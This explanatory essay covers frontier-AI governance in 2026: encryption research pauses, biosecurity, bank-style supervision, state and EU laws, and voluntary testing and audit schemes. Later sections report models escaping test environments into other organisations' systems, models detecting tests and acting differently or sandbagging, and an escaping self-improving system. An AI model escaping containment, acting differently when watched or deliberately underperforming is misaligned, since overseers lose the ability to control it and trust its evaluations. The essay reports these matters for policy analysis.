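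The new standards may not last either. On November 30, Anthropic published separate results on the mathematics behind two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It found no practical attack but said it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run, according to Otto. Organisations therefore need crypto-agility, the ability to replace one algorithm with another without rebuilding the system. That costs more than a single replacement, but it would shorten the response to the next discovery.

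### The request to pause the research

VandeHei reports that the administration asked the laboratories to pause their work on breaking encryption, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the results. Barrett (2026) reports in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA pushed back on December 8 against reports of such a request. The companies' own statement doesn't mention a pause. In it, they say they have tightened security around their most capable models and are adding safeguards to stop both public and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

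*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues against slowing the research. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography, and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She supports caution about what researchers publish, especially when people need time to repair systems in use, but opposes slowing discovery itself. People trust an encryption method because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. She also thinks nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would leave adversaries free to find it first.

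The case for a pause is strongest if adversaries would learn of an attack mainly through theft, because they can't steal a result that doesn't exist. Goldwasser's argument is strongest if they can make the discovery themselves, which seems likely within a few years given how quickly other laboratories have caught up in hacking. A compromise would be to stop looking for better attacks on an old algorithm once the companies know enough to justify replacing it, but continue research on the replacements. By then, a more efficient attack on the old algorithm would help attackers more than defenders. Research on the replacements is much more valuable because it could find flaws before the whole world has installed them.

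### Preparing for a biological attack

Toner offers a rough sketch of biosecurity measures, though she stresses that she isn't an expert. Governments could expand monitoring of key materials and services, including screening DNA orders. They could pay for drugs and vaccines that work against many pathogens, such as a universal flu vaccine, and for factories that can quickly increase production. They could also stockpile protective equipment and build better systems to detect outbreaks.

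In 2025, Toner argued that the buffer for one biological danger had already begun. OpenAI had written, in discussing its Deep Research system, that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner thought this forecast was clear enough to start preparing. Companies have released far more capable models since then, so any preparation governments put off in 2025 is now late.

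DNA screening is probably the quickest of these measures to expand, because it applies to a limited number of companies that already know their customers. It is also easy to get around, because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, and the others may miss sequences designed with AI. Protective equipment takes longer to buy and store but doesn't depend on identifying the pathogen, so a government can start stockpiling before it has a precise forecast.

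Vaccines are the hardest to fit into a buffer of months. Companies took about eleven months to turn the published genome of the Covid-19 virus into an authorised vaccine, which was exceptionally fast, and most of the world waited longer. By then the virus had spread worldwide. The buffer is therefore useful for work on factories, trial procedures and broad-spectrum drugs, which would shorten those eleven months for any new virus.

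Preparation for biological threats is much harder to assess than preparation for cyberattacks. Anyone can count software patches, though imperfectly, and a company can hire people to attack its network and see whether they get in. A government can count masks and run exercises, but it learns how well its defences work against an epidemic only when one happens. This also makes the spending easier to cut in years without an epidemic.

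### What preparation leaves uncovered

Many of the most important systems are much harder to repair than a browser that updates itself. A water company may have controllers that nobody can update, and replacing them takes money and planned shutdowns. For such a company, a few extra months are useful mainly for disconnecting equipment from the internet and rehearsing a switch to manual operation.

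Some harms have no good defence, however long society has to prepare. Bernardi and colleagues mention that people have already used open-weight models to make fake intimate images of real people. A court can punish whoever made an image and a website can delete it, but neither can make the people who saw it forget. When society can do little to prevent misuse of a capability and remedies come too late, the case for restricting the capability itself is stronger, even if the restriction won't last.

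It is also unfair that AI companies earn money from each new model while volunteers, hospitals and utilities have to do most of the adapting. Anthropic has helped by paying for scans and outside reviewers and by working with a foundation that supports open-source maintainers. But maintainers can't avoid the effects of better hacking models, and the companies that profit from those models have no general duty to pay for the repairs.

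Toner limits her argument to misuse because societies have long experience of people misusing new tools and usually adjust over time, but have no experience with machines more capable than humans. Bernardi and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic. One of their worked examples is a gradual loss of control, in which people increasingly rely on AI systems to make decisions. People might adapt, for instance, by keeping staff who can still do the work and by making important decisions easy to reverse.

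A system that escaped suddenly would be much harder to adapt to. The framework holds the dangerous capability fixed while society improves its defences. That assumption is reasonable for published weights in the hands of a criminal gang. It fails if the system can study the defences, acquire more compute and improve itself, because the system could then use the same time to prepare.

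## Disclosure, outside testing and supervision

People can start preparing earlier if they know what a new model can do before attackers get it. Currently, they usually find out when the developer chooses to tell them. Koonin doubts that law can stop capable models from spreading, but he supports a law requiring developers to tell the government what their new models can do.

### Supervision modelled on banking

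Koonin proposes that every frontier laboratory operating in the United States keep detailed records of its models' capabilities, their safety test results, the findings of its red teams (people who attack a model to expose its weaknesses), and any incidents. A designated government body could read these records in confidence and require the laboratory to fix a problem before it became a public crisis.

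The idea comes from bank supervision. Bank examiners read a bank's internal files, question its managers and give it a rating, but they don't approve each loan. They keep the rating secret, partly because a bad one could start a run on the bank. Secrecy would be useful in AI too, since a full account of how somebody got a model to help design a weapon would help the next person do the same. A company is also more likely to write down an embarrassing result if its competitors won't read it. But secrecy also prevents the public from seeing whether the examiners are doing their job.

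Koonin warns that documentation rules can become "compliance theater", with companies filling in forms but changing nothing. Examiners can guard against this by retesting a random sample of reported fixes. Suppose a laboratory's records list hundreds of problems as fixed, but one fix in five doesn't work. If an examiner retests ten, the chance of catching at least one bad fix is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The examining body would need engineers to run the models as well as lawyers to read the files.

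An AI examiner would also have to act on what it found. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not made the bank fix its problems quickly enough. An AI examiner would have even less time, because a laboratory can release several models in a year.

Under the banking approach, regulators supervise a company rather than a product. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, also argue that frontier laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. This avoids one weakness of a compute threshold, which covers more small developers as training gets cheaper. But a small company can also build a dangerous model, particularly by distilling a stronger one, and a law based on company size would not cover it.

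### What the rules required at the end of 2026

Three laws and two voluntary schemes cover much of this ground, though none of them creates the examiner Koonin describes.

| Rule | Who it covers | What they have to do | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for the most capable, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | Document the model; for the most capable, also test it, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher; the European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model |
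| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, with the fullest duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same companies | Similar disclosures, but report incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
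| US executive order of June 2, 2026 | Developers that volunteer | Give the government early access to models with advanced hacking abilities | No penalty |
| White House Accord of September 29, 2026 | Six companies | Set up internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | No legal penalty |

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine their providers began a year later. California's law took effect on January 1, 2026. The amended version of New York's law applies only from January 1, 2027, although Koonin lists the law as having taken effect in 2026. New York comes closest to the banking model in one respect, because its new AI office is part of the state department that supervises banks and insurers.

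None of the three laws requires a company to get permission before releasing a model, but their fines differ greatly. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year, California's maximum fine for one violation equals about ten minutes of revenue, while the EU's equals about eleven days.

The size of the fine matters most when a company has promised to hold a model back. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, which makes a voluntary promise legally binding. Suppose the framework rules out releasing a model until certain safeguards work, and the new model would raise the company's $50 billion annual revenue by 5%. Each month of waiting would then cost about $208 million in lost sales. California's $1 million fine may be enough to get companies to publish documents, but it is too small to stop a release this valuable, even if the company were certain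 to be caught. The EU's maximum fine of $1.5 billion would outweigh a month's gain if the chance of paying it were above about 14%.

California's definition of a critical incident is also too narrow for the government to learn much about proliferation. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, by which time the thief may have made many copies. Companies can show that they comply with Europe's AI Act by following its code of practice, under which they should report such a theft within five days. Early notice would give hospitals and software companies a reason to strengthen their defences sooner.

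*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group wrote to guide the state's policy, recommends a "trust but verify" approach. The law that followed requires rather little verification, since a large developer has to disclose the extent to which it used outside evaluators but doesn't have to use any.

Federal policy could weaken even these state duties. Koonin notes that President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that sought to override state AI rules, and that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a single national standard. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but a federal law could replace California's with weaker duties.

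### Testing by invitation

The federal government already tests models, but only with their developers' consent. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The June order then called for a wider voluntary framework.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets a developer ask the government whether an unfinished model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of hacking ability. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which they can choose together. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, while some industry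 officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Officials reviewed the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August (Goryachev, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, 2026).

The framework has advantages. Intelligence agencies know about attacks that a private tester may never have seen, and a month's notice lets officials warn the operators of power grids and hospitals. But the tests used to decide which models it covers concern only hacking, so a model that could help somebody make a biological virus might not qualify. The threshold is classified, so outsiders can't check it. The order also sets no rule for what happens if the government finds a serious danger and the developer wants to release the model anyway.

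The order rules out mandatory licensing only under its own authority, so officials keep their powers under other laws. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used such powers to block Fable 5, although no statute had been written for that purpose. Developers could therefore skip the government's tests, but the government might still restrict their models.

### Audits under the White House Accord

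The accord that Trump signed in September with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX goes beyond hacking and covers the period before release. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. Developers monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including any that raise the risk of cyberattacks or of biological and chemical weapons. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it independently. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they reveal.

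In December the companies agreed to dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance.

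With these dates, it is easy to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but much harder to tell whether the audit will be any good. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also choose their own auditors, who could end up checking them against standards the companies wrote.

Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but the law does more to keep those auditors honest. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect and discipline the auditors of public companies. AI auditors need similar protection if they are to tell a large client that a profitable model isn't ready. They also need a common standard, or two companies could pass their audits after doing very different amounts of work.

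Mascellino reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Similarly, the Biden White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists voluntary commitments that companies intended to keep until regulations covered the same issues. More than three years later, there is still no general federal law on frontier models.

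The accord may still lead to binding commitments. If a company commits to using its new auditor when it publishes the safety framework California requires, the state can fine it for not doing so. The fine would be small, but a court could examine whether the company had kept its promise.

### The case for approval before release

Disclosure and audits can reveal a danger, but they leave the decision about release to the company. Anthropic's Dario Amodei no longer thinks this is enough. In 2023 and 2024, he thought a law written before anyone knew what form the risks would take might create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers, so Anthropic supported transparency laws in California and New York, and later in Illinois. Mythos Preview's hacking ability convinced him that the risks had become definite enough for stricter rules.

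In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared frontier models to aeroplanes, which have to pass technical tests before they carry passengers. He proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of an AI system, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if it found any of these risks unacceptable. The testers could be a public agency or private organisations that the government authorised and inspected. The law would have to protect against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

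Such a power would be most valuable for open weights, which nobody can recall. It is less important for a hosted model, although attackers could do a lot of damage in the first few days. A rule that applies to every company also keeps those that wait for test results from losing customers to those that skip the tests.

Koonin replies that requiring AI to pass safety tests before release is unlikely to work, because AI has too many risks and uses and changes too quickly. He contrasts AI with medicines, which have an identifiable composition and a mechanism that regulators can test. People may use the same model to write a contract or to attack a bank, and no laboratory can test every use that millions of customers will think of.

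Limiting the tests to four risks answers part of this objection. A regulator would only have to decide whether a model could, for example, help a novice make a known virus, not whether it gives good legal advice. But even one risk is hard to test completely, because a customer can connect the model to new tools or find a way of asking that the testers missed, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5.

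A regulator therefore learns more when a model fails a safety test than when it passes. A model that takes over a well-defended test network can clearly do so, while one that doesn't may only need better instructions. This favours a law that lets government block a model when testers demonstrate a serious danger, over one that makes the developer prove the model safe. Nobody could prove that a general-purpose model is safe, so requiring it would be an example of a problem that Guha, Lawrence and colleagues identify in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, where lawyers propose rules that may be technically impossible to follow.

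Koonin and Amodei are closer than they appear, because Koonin wants examiners to be able to require mitigations, and that can amount to blocking a release. If an examiner finds that a model's biology filter doesn't work and orders the company to repair it before launch, the release is blocked until the company does so. They still differ over what happens when the regulator hasn't decided. Under an approval system the company has to wait, so a slow regulator holds up useful products. If the company can go ahead, as it can under supervision, a dangerous product may be released before the regulator acts. A firm deadline for the regulator would reduce both problems.

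### What a test before release can miss

Some dangers arise before a company has a product to release. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which models got beyond their test environments. A government that examined only finished products would have been too late to prevent any of these incidents.

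This is a good argument for continuous supervision, and Amodei has moved in that direction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he added embedded evaluators to his proposals for legislation. These are outside experts who work inside a laboratory with access similar to an employee's, much as examiners work permanently inside large banks. He also proposed speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of building better AI systems. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators.

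Testing is also limited because a model that behaves better when it expects a test could pass and then act differently with real customers. AISI reported in December 2026 that recent models often suspect they are being tested. This mainly affects tests of behaviour, such as whether a model obeys its instructions when nobody seems to be watching. Tests of ability, such as writing a working exploit, are more reliable because a model can't pass them without the skill, although it might deliberately do badly.

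Evaluators inside a laboratory can reduce the problem by reading records of how staff use a model in their work, where there are fewer signs of a test. Koonin also wants public money for interpretability research, which aims to determine from a network's internal activity what it has learned and how it will behave in unfamiliar conditions. He argues that companies underinvest in this research because everyone shares the benefits. If the research succeeds, evaluators will depend less on how a model behaves when it can detect that it is being tested.

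### What voluntary measures need from law

Companies have done a good deal voluntarily. No law required OpenAI to release GPT-2 in stages or Anthropic to give Mythos Preview to defenders first. Amodei thinks good practice can spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such conversations.

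This probably works on companies that compete for the same engineers and care about the same kind of reputation. A company that competes by having fewer restrictions has less reason to change, and attackers need only one such company.

A company can also drop a voluntary measure when it becomes expensive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and argues that emerging technologies tend to develop in whatever direction makes money. He points out that Amodei wanted to slow a race that his own company, Anthropic, was winning. A leader may benefit from rules that make it harder for others to catch up. That is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to set the threshold and choose the testers, but it doesn't make testing less useful.

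Law can require staged release, vetting and monitoring. A government could enforce FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard for hosted models, or make developers wait for outside test results before publishing the weights of a very capable model. The second rule would have to specify which abilities trigger it, or it would also cover harmless models that students can train.

The law can also protect companies and people who act responsibly. Competitors who agree to delay a release may need an exemption from antitrust law. An engineer who reports that a laboratory has ignored a failed test needs protection from dismissal, which California law gives some employees. Outside researchers need assurance that a company won't sue them for trying to jailbreak its model. These protections cost little and don't require regulators to know which safety method is best.

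Punishing a company for having no reasonable safeguards leaves it more freedom to choose how to protect the public. A court could hold a company liable if the company ignored precautions its competitors routinely took and someone used its model to cause serious harm. Voluntary practice would then help set the legal standard. But liability works badly for the worst cases, since a pandemic could cause far more damage than any company could pay for, and it may be impossible to prove which model the attacker used.

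The EU already combines a voluntary code of practice with binding law. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but it still has to meet the AI Act's requirements and show the Commission how it does so. A company that left the White House Accord would have no comparable duty under federal law.

The European approach also covers foreign developers that offer their models in the EU. The Commission could fine a Chinese company with business in Europe or order it to withdraw a hosted service there. But such an order would not stop people from using weights the company had already published, and a developer with no European business could ignore a fine.

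*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals for a federal law have been poorly received outside Anthropic. AI legislation has largely stalled in Congress, but *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that this could change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. They would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto.
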